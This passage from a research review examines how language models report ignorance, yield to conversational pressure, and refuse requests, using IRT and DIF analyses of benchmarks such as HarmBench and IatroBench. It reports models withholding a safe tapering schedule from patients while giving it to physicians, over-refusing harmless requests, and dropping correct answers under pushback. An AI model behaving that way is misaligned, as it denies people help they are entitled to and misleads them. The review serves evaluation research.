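| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Gemma often changed its answer after advice that was right half the time, which is uninformative on a two-option question. On average, its confidence moved 2.58 times as far as it should have after disagreement, but only 1.095 times as far after agreement. GPT-4o also overreacted to disagreement. Since the models had to pick one of the options, the experiment can't show whether a model that lost confidence would have said "I don't know" if allowed.

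### The same task whole or in parts

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a user gives a model information gradually. In one of their 600 tasks, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the conversation version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the other facts one at a time.

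Across six types of task, 15 models performed 39% worse on average when they received the task in pieces over a conversation than when they received it whole in one prompt. When they received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, they kept 95.1% of their single-prompt performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Each model attempted each task ten times. In conversation, its best attempts were only 16% worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled. Running each conversation once therefore gives a much noisier measure than running each single prompt once.

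Part of the problem is that the models often proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it. When the user restated all the facts in a final message, GPT-4o's average score on four of the task types rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still below the 93.0 it got from the original prompt. *HalluHard* (2026), which tests models in conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, also found more unsupported statements in later turns, as early errors carried forward.

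*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models misjudge what the user wants and have not lost any ability. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) reports a result that fits this view. Small models trained to imitate, in conversation, their own behaviour on complete prompts recovered 92–100% of their single-prompt performance.

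When Jay's friend has given no numbers yet, the model should say that the information is missing. A model that guesses instead has failed to report its ignorance, but Laban and colleagues' main scores measure only how well the model eventually does the task.

### Confidence from turn to turn

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence across formats more directly. Four models had to guess a city or an object from a series of clues, presented either as a dialogue or as a summary in one prompt. Accuracy was similar in both formats, but confidence differed. In the city game, Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence fell from 87% in the dialogue to 73% with the summary, while the 70B version's rose from 81% to 88%. Because these shifts went in opposite directions, no single correction would make the ratings comparable between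 formats. The ratings were also far too high in the dialogue, where each model guessed fewer than 20% of the cities correctly.

In the same study, adding an empty exchange to the dialogue ("Is this a valid hint?" "Yes.") raised P(True) from 74% to 85% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 67% in Qwen2.5 72B. For these models, a longer conversation increased this measure of confidence even without new evidence.

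Persuasion can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked trivia questions and then urged the model to change its answer. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 22 to 42 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 26 to 31 in Gemma 2 9B.

### Whether "I don't know" survives

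There is little direct evidence on whether a report of ignorance holds in a second turn. The closest test with detailed results is by Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* They collected wrong answers that four open models had given to hard research questions, then showed each model its own wrong answer in a new conversation. The answer appeared either as the model's earlier statement ("The answer is…") or as a claim by a user who was certain of it and asked for confirmation. In one condition, the models also received passages on the topic that didn't contain the correct answer, so "I don't know" was often a sensible reply.

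With these passages, the confident earlier statement lowered Gemma 4 31B's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points, from about 71% to 39%. Of the 383 questions Gemma had abstained on without the statement, it still abstained on 190 and adopted the wrong answer on 160. The insistent user hardly changed Gemma's abstention rate but raised gpt-oss-120b's by 41.3 points and Qwen3.5's by 21.1. Nemotron almost never abstained in any version. Conversation therefore didn't shift all the models' thresholds in the same direction.

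Pressure can also make a model report ignorance when it has the answer. When the passage contained the answer, the insistent user lowered gpt-oss's accuracy from 94.9% to 82.4% and raised its abstention rate from 0.4% to 8.3%. However, Pagadala and colleagues counted it as an abstention when the model said it couldn't confirm the claim, and the insistent version changed both the speaker and the wording, so some of the increase may come from the request for confirmation. Gemma's "I don't know" replies also came from separate runs, so it was never pressed to answer after admitting ignorance in the same conversation.

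*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tests whether a model that abstains will keep abstaining. The researchers removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, so that "NA" was the right reply, then suggested wrong options one after another. Larger models were better at keeping correct answers, but not consistently better at keeping "NA". But as with other "none of these" options, choosing "NA" doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the answer.

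### Ignorance and withholding

A model may also give less information because of who seems to be asking. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) contains 22 pairs of medical scenarios, each with one version from a patient and one from a physician. In one pair, a patient has ten days of alprazolam left, cannot see a psychiatrist for six weeks, and asks how to reduce the dose safely. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule in all five graded replies, but gave a psychiatrist one for the same case in all five.

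Gringras scored omissions from 0 (none that matter) to 4 (complete failure to engage). Across five models, the average score was 0.38 points higher for patients when Claude Opus 4.6 scored the replies using a detailed protocol, and 0.22 points higher when Gemini 3 Flash scored a different set of replies. For eight of the pairs, Gringras also used a checklist of what a good reply should contain and marked the items likely to conflict with safety training. The table shows how much of the checklist the replies covered, with half credit for partial coverage.

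| Model | Sensitive items: patient / physician | Other items: patient / physician |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 72.4% / 90.5% | 83.1% / 83.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.8% / 90.0% | 75.5% / 87.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.4% / 54.8% | 34.5% / 36.6% |
| All five models | 68.9% / 82.0% | 71.2% / 72.9% |

If a model gives physicians a checklist item but omits it for patients, the omission is unlikely to come from ignorance. DeepSeek is the clearest example, because only its sensitive items differ between the two versions. Claude Opus omitted more sensitive and non-sensitive items for patients, so its gap may partly reflect other differences between the prompts. Gringras classifies Llama 4 as incompetent because it did badly in both versions, but judging by the checklist, it also seems to have withheld some information.

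The pairs don't isolate the user's identity, because the wording and type of request also differ, and every pair differs in at least one clinical detail. The gap for a single model depends heavily on the scorer. Claude Opus's gap was 0.65 when it scored itself and 0.06 when Gemini scored it. GPT-5.2 returned no text to a third of the physician prompts, probably because it reached the length limit, and counting these empty replies as omissions changed its gap from +0.41 to −0.52.

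IatroBench uses single prompts and measures missing information, not claims of ignorance. Claude Opus openly refused to give the patient a schedule. A reply that only recommends seeing a doctor is more ambiguous because, as *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out, it does not show what the model has withheld. A tester could add a second turn in which the user says they are a physician. If the model then supplies the information, it probably had it in the first turn.

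### Why invariance is harder to define

In a test of invariance, every model must answer the same item, but in a conversation the second item includes the model's first reply. If one model has answered "Oasis" and another "The Stone Roses", asking both "Are you sure?" gives them different items. Giving every model the same scripted conversation solves this, but the script will then attribute to some models replies they would never have produced.

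When a model changes its answer after a follow-up question, the change may be a proper update, deference to the user or noise. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, where the model drops a right answer because the user pushes back without new information, from rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence.

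Random variation in a model's answers can look like yielding to a challenge or correcting a mistake. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly on each attempt, and it gets 70 right at first. If the tester asks again in a fresh chat, on average 21 of those 70 answers will become wrong and 21 of the 30 wrong answers will become right. The model appears to abandon 30% of its right answers and correct 70% of its wrong ones, although nobody has challenged it or given it evidence.

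### Separating updates, deference and noise

A tester can separate these explanations by continuing the conversation in several ways from the same first replies. The invented results below show how many replies change in each group of 100 right answers, 100 wrong answers and 100 "I don't know" replies.

| First reply | Same question in a fresh chat | "Please give your final answer." | "Are you sure?" | A passage containing the answer |
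| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 10 | 2 | 22 | 2 |
| Wrong answer | 30 | 5 | 25 | 85 |
| "I don't know" | 20 | 5 | 45 | 90 |

Repeating the question in a fresh chat measures random variation in the model's answers. The neutral request for a final answer is a better baseline for the challenge "Are you sure?", because the model can see its first reply in both cases. Compared with that baseline, the challenge changes 20 more right answers and 20 more wrong ones. The model therefore reacts to the challenge without distinguishing its mistakes from its correct answers, which looks like deference. It does update properly when it receives the passage.

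The challenge also makes the model replace 40 more "I don't know" replies with answers. The tester can check whether the model could already have answered these questions correctly by counting how many of the new answers are right and comparing them with its best guesses in a fresh chat. If few are right, the challenge has mainly lowered the model's threshold for answering.

The overall rate of "I don't know" could stay the same despite these changes. After "Are you sure?", 55 of the original 100 such replies remain. If 45 of the 47 abandoned answers become "I don't know", the total is still 100, but nearly half of the replies now concern different questions. The tester therefore needs to compare replies to each question before and after the follow-up, using the paired and repeated-measures methods described earlier.

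The wording of the challenge also needs to vary. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) averages over 11 challenges, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately", because more aggressive ones produced more agreement. The tester can put the same sentence in the user's turn and in the model's own to separate the effect of the speaker from that of the wording. Confidence ratings should be requested in a separate copy of the conversation, since *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that asking for a rating with the answer made models easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set.

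## Item-by-item audits of refusal and of translated tests

Most format experiments so far compare total scores or pairs of replies. Researchers have also applied the formal item-level methods, item response theory (IRT) and tests for differential item functioning (DIF), to language models, but not to compare question formats. One audit compares different developers' models on harmful requests, and another compares languages on translated questions. A third study uses IRT to estimate how many traits a set of safety benchmarks measures.

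### Whether HarmBench measures one tendency to refuse

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HELM Safety, a public ranking of models hosted by Stanford University. Four of its five datasets could plausibly measure how consistently a model refuses harmful requests. Nearly every model passed nearly every item on three of those four, so only HarmBench was useful for distinguishing between models. The 81 models had an average pass rate of 67% on it.

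The audit covers 398 HarmBench items: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer context, and 100 requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. If a single tendency to refuse determined all the replies, one latent variable should predict them about as well as three. To test this, the researchers hid a fifth of the replies, fitted several statistical models to the rest, and compared how well each predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five different splits.

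Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a statistical model assigned to the result that occurred. Lower scores are better. Always predicting a 67% chance of a pass would score about 0.63. The last column below converts each log-loss back to a typical probability.

| Latent variables | What differs between items | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
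| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Difficulty | 0.330 | 72% |
| One | Difficulty and discrimination | 0.470 | 63% |
| One | Difficulty, discrimination and guessing rate | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three, one per type of request | Difficulty | 0.263 | 77% |
| Three, one per type of request | Difficulty and discrimination | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven, one per kind of harm | Difficulty and discrimination | 0.255 | 77% |

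A model with three latent variables predicted better than one with a single variable in every split. Seven variables did very slightly better than three, but Stewart and colleagues prefer the three-variable model because it is simpler.

The second row looks wrong. Letting discrimination vary makes a statistical model more flexible, so it should fit the training data at least as well as the model in the first row. The published figures imply that it fitted them much worse, so the software probably failed to find the best solution. Stewart and colleagues used variational inference, a fast approximate method. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared it with three other methods on simulated benchmark data and found that methods able to handle large benchmarks can give unreliable results when the set of language models is small or unusually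 distributed. The case against a single latent variable doesn't depend on the second row, because three variables also do better than one when only difficulty varies (0.263 against 0.330).

The estimated tendencies to refuse direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.785, but the tendency to refuse copyright requests correlated with them at only 0.451 and 0.603, respectively. Stewart and colleagues suggest that copyright items differ because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. A model that can't recall a song's lyrics might therefore pass without any tendency to refuse, so the benchmark could be counting some ignorance as refusal.

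*BenchMIRT* (2026), a separate analysis from the American research institute Ai2, supports the split. It applied multidimensional item response theory to 100 open models on 16 benchmarks and found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. HarmBench's direct and contextual items aligned with safety much more than its copyright items did. Ignorance and refusal are more clearly mixed in WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge that gives a model the same credit for refusing as for not knowing. WMDP scores fell as general reasoning rose (a correlation of −0.89) and had no significant correlation with safety.

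Without the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests had only a small advantage (0.278 against 0.293), although it appeared in all five new splits. Two abilities can be detectably different but nearly interchangeable. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) used about 14 million answers to show that ability on science and mathematics questions differs from ability on the rest of MMLU, but the two correlated at 0.965. The correlation of 0.785 between direct and contextual requests leaves more room for language models to rank differently on the two, so a score for direct requests isn't enough for a tester who cares about contextual ones.

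### How a mixed score creates DIF

Stewart and colleagues then tested whether individual items work the same way for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated tendency to refuse and used the Mantel-Haenszel test to compare the two developers' models within each band. To set a strict cutoff, they simulated 5,000 sets of replies with no differential item functioning and chose a value that only 5% of the sets would exceed on any item. They also used a looser cutoff that applies to each item separately.

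| Score used for matching | Items above the strict cutoff | Items above the looser cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One overall score | 13 | 94 |
| A separate score for each type of request | 1 | 50 |
| Expected if no item had DIF | Usually 0 | About 20 |

Under the strict cutoff, DIF between the developers nearly disappeared once the researchers matched models on the relevant type of request. To see why matching on an overall score can produce DIF, suppose one model from each developer takes a test with 300 harmful requests and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

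| | Developer A's model | Developer B's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused | 240 of 300 (80%) | 210 of 300 (70%) |
| Copyright requests refused | 60 of 100 (60%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| All requests refused | 300 of 400 (75%) | 300 of 400 (75%) |

A tester would compare these two models because their overall scores match. On a typical copyright item, the odds of refusal are 9 to 1 for B and 1.5 to 1 for A, so B's odds are six times as high. On a typical harmful request, A's odds are 1.7 times as high as B's. Every item appears to favour one developer, although no item is faulty. This happens because the score used for matching combines two traits, and the developers' models have them in different proportions.

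This is a standard explanation of DIF in people. *Reducing Differential Item Functioning via Process Data* (2025) attributes it to extra traits that affect the answers and are distributed differently across groups. If the tester matches on copyright scores instead, they compare B's model with A's models that also refuse about 90% of copyright requests, and the difference disappears.

A difference in average scores also does not imply DIF. Closed models passed 77.6% of HarmBench and open models passed 50.7%, but no item exceeded the strict DIF cutoff, even when models were matched on overall score.

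### What narrower matching can hide

The fall from 13 flagged items to one may understate the remaining differences. At the looser cutoff, 50 items still differ between OpenAI and Anthropic, about two and a half times the number expected by chance. When the researchers matched by kind of harm instead of type of request, two cybercrime items still exceeded the strict cutoff.

The test also had little power because it used 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, an average of fewer than four Anthropic models in each of the three bands. Several of these are versions of the same model, and their similarity could create apparent differences between developers. The overall matching score also probably came from the faulty statistical model. If so, some of the 13 flags could reflect poor estimates of the models' tendencies.

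Matching models on a narrower score can also hide a real difference. Suppose developer B trains its models to refuse every request for song lyrics, and all 100 copyright items ask for lyrics. The policy raises B's refusals on every item, and therefore its copyright score. The tester then compares B's models with A's models that refuse as many of these requests because they are generally more cautious. No item stands out, although the developers' models refuse for different reasons.

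If only 30 of the items asked for lyrics, the policy would be easier to detect. B's model might refuse all 30 and 30 of the other 70, while A's refuses 60% of each kind. Both models would score 60 on copyright, but the lyrics items would now favour B and the others would favour A. Narrower matching can reveal a policy that affects part of a category, but not one that affects all of it. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their narrower scores can absorb developer differences, because they calculate those scores from the same items they are testing.

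The usual refinements don't solve this problem. *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), a review of the methods, describes leaving the studied item out of the matching score, and "purification", which repeatedly removes flagged items from that score. Leaving out one lyrics request still leaves the other 99 in the score. Purification can help when a minority of items shift, but when all of them shift, there is no sound score to start from.

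Another option is to test for DIF and for the number of traits a test measures at the same time. *Joint Assessment of the Differential Item Functioning and Latent Trait Dimensionality* (2012) did this with national tests taken by Italian middle-school students. A single score was adequate for mathematics but not for Italian, especially the grammar section. Testing both together avoids choosing a matching score before checking that it measures a single trait, but it would be difficult with only 32 language models.

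The scoring could also have affected both parts of the HarmBench audit. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B judged every reply on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a pass only if both gave the highest mark. A refusal that one judge marked down by a point therefore counted the same as full compliance. If one developer's models often decline and then add related information, this rule could make a difference in style show up as DIF. Both judges are among the 81 models, so they graded some of their own replies. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that a different cutoff or HarmBench's original scoring method could change the results.

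### The same models in eleven languages

Comparing languages is closer to comparing formats, because the same models can answer every version of each question. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested 102 open models on the 250 arithmetic problems of MGSM in 11 languages. They also tested 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU, a translated version of MMLU, in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters.

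Dhar and colleagues fitted a separate IRT model in each language, and for MMLU in each of six subject areas. Separate fits can't show whether the questions are harder in Swahili or the models are less able in that language, so the researchers used anchor items to put the languages on a common scale.

The anchors are the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least across languages. On MGSM, this gave 63 anchors and left 187 items to test. The anchors determine how much of a change in difficulty is attributed to the language as a whole.

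Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of −1.0 in English and 0.5 in Swahili, so items are generally 1.5 units harder in Swahili. If another item moves from 0.2 to 2.9, it has become 2.7 units harder, which is 1.2 more than the anchors. A model with a 50% chance of answering that item before the extra shift would have a 23% chance after it. Dhar and colleagues tested whether each such shift was larger than chance would explain, correcting for the number of items tested.

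| | MGSM | Global MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tested items with significant DIF relative to English, on average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average size of the shift in difficulty, all tested items | 1.14 | 1.50 |

Swahili, with a rate of 69%, raises the MMLU average considerably, since the other five languages averaged about 24%. Among items flagged in either test, the average shift corresponds to a change of about 38 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer.

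Difficulty was nevertheless the item property most stable across languages. The rank correlation between two languages averaged about 0.5 for difficulty, 0.35 for the guessing rate and 0.10 for discrimination. Low correlations can come from imprecise estimates, so the researchers split the models into random halves and compared the estimates from each half within each language. The discrimination estimates correlated at about 0.61. Correcting for that amount of noise would raise the correlation between languages for discrimination to only about 0.14.

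Discrimination is the IRT counterpart of a loading, so this is evidence against metric invariance. An item that separates strong models from weak ones in English may not do so in Japanese. Discrimination estimates can also depend on the software. Dhar and colleagues avoided variational inference for discrimination because its estimates had a correlation of only 0.13 with those from the method they used instead. The HarmBench audit used the program they rejected, so its discrimination estimates are doubtful.

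The low stability of discrimination also complicates the DIF results, because the DIF test assumed that all items discriminate equally. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 1 in both languages but a discrimination of 1.5 in English and 0.5 in Swahili. A model with an ability of 0 has an 18% chance of answering it in English and a 38% chance in Swahili. If only difficulty is allowed to change, the item will appear about one unit easier in Swahili. Some of the reported shifts in difficulty may therefore be changes in discrimination.

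Results by subject also depend on the measure. Dhar and colleagues describe questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) as more stable across languages because their order of difficulty changes less. But STEM questions also had the highest rate of DIF of the six subject areas, at 45.1%, compared with 23.5% for the humanities. Both can be true if STEM questions vary widely in difficulty, since an item's difficulty can then change a lot without much change in its rank.

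### Anchors chosen for their stability

Choosing the most stable items as anchors is reasonable when nothing better is available, but it affects what the percentages mean. The 48.3% for MGSM refers only to the less stable three quarters of the test. If none of the anchors has DIF, the share is about 36% for all of MGSM and about 24% for all of MMLU. Some anchors will also look stable by luck, because the researchers chose them using the same replies they then analysed.

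Very easy and very hard items may be overrepresented among the anchors. A question that almost every model answers correctly in every language stays near the top of the ranking even if the translation is flawed. Such items give little information about difficulty, so they set the scale poorly. A question can also change in Swahili while staying stable in most of the other languages, four of which are closely related European ones in the MMLU sample.

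A larger problem is that stable ranks don't rule out a common shift. If translation made every anchor one unit harder, their order would stay the same, and the method would subtract the shift from every other item. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from particular items, not a language-wide effect. Their test shows large differences between items, but it removes any language-wide effect before the DIF analysis, so it can't rule one out.

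*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives a direct example of this kind of shift. Models received HarmBench requests with an added instruction to be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every request, and in others only to one category of harm or to requests containing a trigger phrase. The researchers then looked for patterns of replies that would be unlikely for a model with that overall tendency to refuse, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones.

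This check caught 90% of the runs where the instruction applied to one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, with a false-positive rate of 10%. It caught only 35% of the runs where the instruction applied to every request. In those runs, the models' estimated tendency to refuse rose by a median of 1.69 units, which would take a model from refusing an item with a discrimination of 1 half the time to refusing it 84% of the time. Comparing each model's new estimate with its earlier one caught 84% of these runs, so detecting a general shift required a fixed reference from outside the new replies.

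### Repeated and related respondents

The translation audit's estimates of chance error have two weaknesses, which bias them in opposite directions. Dhar and colleagues estimated each item's difficulty separately in each language. The same models answered in both languages, which should make the errors in the two estimates correlated, but the paper describes no adjustment for this.

Suppose each estimate has a standard error of 0.25. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.35, and a shift of 0.6 isn't significant. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.25 and the same shift is significant. A test that ignores the repeated respondents would therefore miss some DIF.

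But the models are also related to each other. Paquin and Jain found that 1,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Dhar and colleagues also used, included only 869 distinct versions and 50 combinations of model family and size. If 102 related models give as much information as 51 unrelated ones, the standard error rises by about 40%. In the example, that would exactly cancel the first problem, but in practice nobody knows which effect is larger. Resampling whole families of models, with all their replies in every language, would account for both effects.

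It is also unclear what a model's "ability" means when the language changes. A model may be worse at arithmetic in Telugu, or it may be equally good at arithmetic but fail to understand the question. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that matching models on ability is poorly defined in this setting. Matching across question formats is easier if the construct is the model's stored knowledge, which doesn't change with the format, but just as hard if the construct is the tendency to report ignorance, which a prompt might alter.

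### Eight safety benchmarks and three factors

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the structure of safety scores more broadly, using 5,255 items and 192 models. They fitted a separate IRT model to each of eight benchmarks, which gave every language model eight estimated levels. They then ran a factor analysis on these levels for the 134 models with a valid score for every item. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%.

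| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests that look harmful), which runs in the opposite direction | Language-model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA; Do-Not-Answer (harmful requests) | A text-similarity measure; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (harmful requests); Health-ORSC (health requests) | Phrase matching |

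The number of factors is uncertain. The comparative fit index rose from 0.88 with two factors to 0.97 with three, but other criteria supported two. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident only that there are at least two.

The third factor could come from the scoring. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks that use phrase matching, which can miss indirect refusals. AdvBench contains harmful requests, so if content determined the grouping, it would more likely group with HarmBench than with a health benchmark. If some models refuse indirectly more often than others, phrase matching would lower their scores on both AdvBench and Health-ORSC and make the two correlate. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would show whether the factor remains.

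The "truthfulness" factor also needs cautious interpretation because one of its two benchmarks measures refusal. But the factor's correlation with refusal strictness was only 0.01, so a model's general readiness to refuse barely predicts its score on the factor.

Refusal strictness has better support. Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both correlated at about −0.7 with scores on OR-Bench-Hard. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so the factor resembles a threshold for refusing more than an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A test of ignorance that contained only questions the models can't answer could have the same fault, because a model that abstained on everything would get a perfect score.

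Unlike the HarmBench audit, this study treats HarmBench as a single scale. The two conflict less than they seem to, because this study used 296 items, which suggests that it left out the 100 copyright requests that caused most of the separation.

### Using formats as the groups

A tester could adapt the HarmBench audit to compare question formats by asking roughly 80 models factual questions, both in free text and as multiple choice with an "I don't know" option. The questions could include obscure facts, questions with no definite answer, and requests for private information, to test whether one latent variable explains all the ways a model declines to answer. A scorer would need to record abstentions, refusals, and partial or ambiguous replies as three separate categories.

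The DIF test would compare the formats among models with similar scores on a separate set of free-text questions. Both groups would contain the same models, so differences between developers couldn't cause an item to be flagged. The simulations that set the cutoff would have to generate each model's two replies jointly. The tester should report results from matching on the overall score and from matching on the score for each kind of question. If the second method flags fewer items, that could mean either that the overall score mixed different traits or that the narrower scores hid a real effect.

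The translation audit needs fewer changes. Four formats would replace the languages: free text, multiple choice, the yes/no question about knowledge, and a scripted conversation. Every model would answer every item in every format. The outcome would be whether the model reported ignorance, and an item's "difficulty" would be how strong a model's tendency to report ignorance must be before it does so on that item. The anchors should be the fixed free-text questions described earlier, not the items that change least.

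The tester would also need to repeat each format unchanged. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this, the typical model's result changed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items but on 25% of TruthfulQA items, where the scoring is sensitive to small differences in wording. A 25% gap between two formats could therefore be ordinary variation between runs. The tester should run all the formats in the same period, too. One commercially hosted model's results changed on 33.6% of TruthfulQA items over two months, compared with the 2.0% expected from resampling, so its developer or host had probably changed something.

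The study of eight benchmarks could become a multitrait-multimethod design if the tester replaced the benchmarks with measures of three traits (reporting ignorance, refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully), each in three formats. That would give nine estimated levels per model, and 134 models should be enough to show whether the levels group by trait or by format, provided that one scoring method covers all nine. This would be easier than fitting every item at once, but the tester would still need the item-level comparison to see whether an item has the same loading in two formats, with enough models to estimate discrimination reliably. In the safety study, the 25 HarmBench items that seemed to discriminate best in one half of the models kept only 38% of that discrimination in the other half, or 76% after the researchers added statistical constraints.

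## Whether separate measures of honesty agree across models

If honesty were a single trait, models that hold back when they don't know an answer would also state sensible confidence and describe their own behaviour accurately. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) compares the first two using a score called the Epistemic Honesty Quotient. Its 3,000 questions come in four kinds, 750 of each: invented people, places and works; events after the model's training data ended; real but obscure facts; and documents with the answer blacked out. The main analysis covers 14 models, all answering without a search tool or extended reasoning. This excluded some newer models whose reasoning the researchers couldn't switch off.

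A program labelled each reply as an abstention, a hedged answer, an unqualified correct answer or an unqualified wrong answer. If A, H, C and W are the counts of these labels and n is their total, the three sub-scores are

Restraint = (A + H) / n

Avoiding false claims = 1 − W / n

Calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The calibration score uses only the N unqualified answers. It sorts them into ten bands by stated confidence, with n_b answers in band b, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence. The overall quotient gives the three sub-scores weights of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25.

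Suppose a model abstains or hedges on 60 of 100 questions, gets 10 right and 30 wrong, and states 75% confidence in all 40 answers. Its restraint is 0.60 and its score for avoiding false claims is 0.70. It gets 25% of its answers right, so its calibration is 1 − (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.50. Its quotient is 0.62.

### Two scores that overlap by definition

The four counts add up to n, so the second sub-score equals the first plus C / n, the rate of unqualified correct answers. In the example, the second sub-score is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. Half the test consists of questions about invented things and blacked-out documents, for which no answer can count as correct, so the two sub-scores are identical on that half.

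| Model | Restraint | Avoiding false claims | Calibration | Quotient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Across the 14 models, the first two sub-scores correlate at 0.99, but this isn't evidence that they reflect a single trait. Restraint ranges from 0.28 to 0.86, while the rate of unqualified correct answers ranges only from 0.03 to 0.13. With those spreads, the two sub-scores would correlate at about 0.99 even if that rate were unrelated to restraint. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and don't present the two sub-scores as independent dimensions.

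Calibration, measured separately, had no detectable correlation with restraint (0.33, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.67). GPT-5.4-mini rarely showed restraint but had the second-best calibration, while Gemma 4 31B showed restraint twice as often and had the worst.

### What 14 models can show

With 14 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level, so a study of this size would miss a true correlation of 0.5 about half the time. The result rules out a near-perfect link between restraint and calibration, but not a moderate one.

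The estimate also depends heavily on one developer's models. The four Claude models have the four highest restraint scores, and three of them have above-average calibration. Without those four, the correlation in the published scores is −0.33 instead of 0.33. Ten models are too few to make the negative figure reliable, but the change of sign shows that the data establish little about models in general.

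The labelling program also introduced error. Two people independently labelled 560 of the replies and agreed closely on whether a reply showed restraint (kappa 0.94), but the program agreed less well with the final human labels (kappa 0.67). It understated restraint by 14 percentage points on average. The published figures imply that this error was about 6 points for the Claude models and 17 for the others, so the measure isn't invariant across developers. The human labels still put the four Claude models in the top four places, but with a smaller lead.

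Stated confidence also means different things after different replies. Şenol and colleagues told the models to report zero confidence if they had given no answer, but the models did so in only 7% to 80% of abstentions. Many of the other ratings were at or near 100%, perhaps because the models were rating their decision to abstain. The researchers therefore left abstentions out of the calibration score. Including them would mix confidence in an answer with confidence in the decision not to give one.

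### Missing knowledge and missing text

The ranking changes considerably if only the document questions count. Amazon's Nova Pro moves from tenth on invented things to first on documents, and Claude 4 Sonnet moves from first to eleventh. Quotients on the other three kinds of question correlate with each other at 0.82 to 0.95, but their correlations with the document quotient are only −0.21 to 0.02. The intervals for those three low correlations do not extend above 0.39, so a strong positive link is unlikely.

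A plausible explanation is that a model has to detect a gap in a text for the document questions and a gap in what it has learned for the others. Scoring may also contribute, because every unqualified answer to a document question is wrong. The calibration score there is therefore one minus the average confidence in those answers. If a model gave unqualified answers to only 5% of these questions, that average would come from about 38 answers.

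The document questions have the best control for excessive caution. The researchers restored the missing text in 259 documents, and the models then answered 99.2% of the questions correctly. When the text was missing, they withheld an answer 96.6% of the time. They were therefore reacting to the missing information. The other three kinds of question have no matched answerable versions, so a model could score well on them by declining to answer almost everything.

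### A questionnaire written for language models

Restraint and calibration scores measure what a model does, while a questionnaire records what the model says it does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* uses statements about the behaviour of AI assistants, such as "I state things plainly without qualifying language," rather than human personality traits. The models rated each of 240 statements from 1 to 5, in 30 separate conversations.

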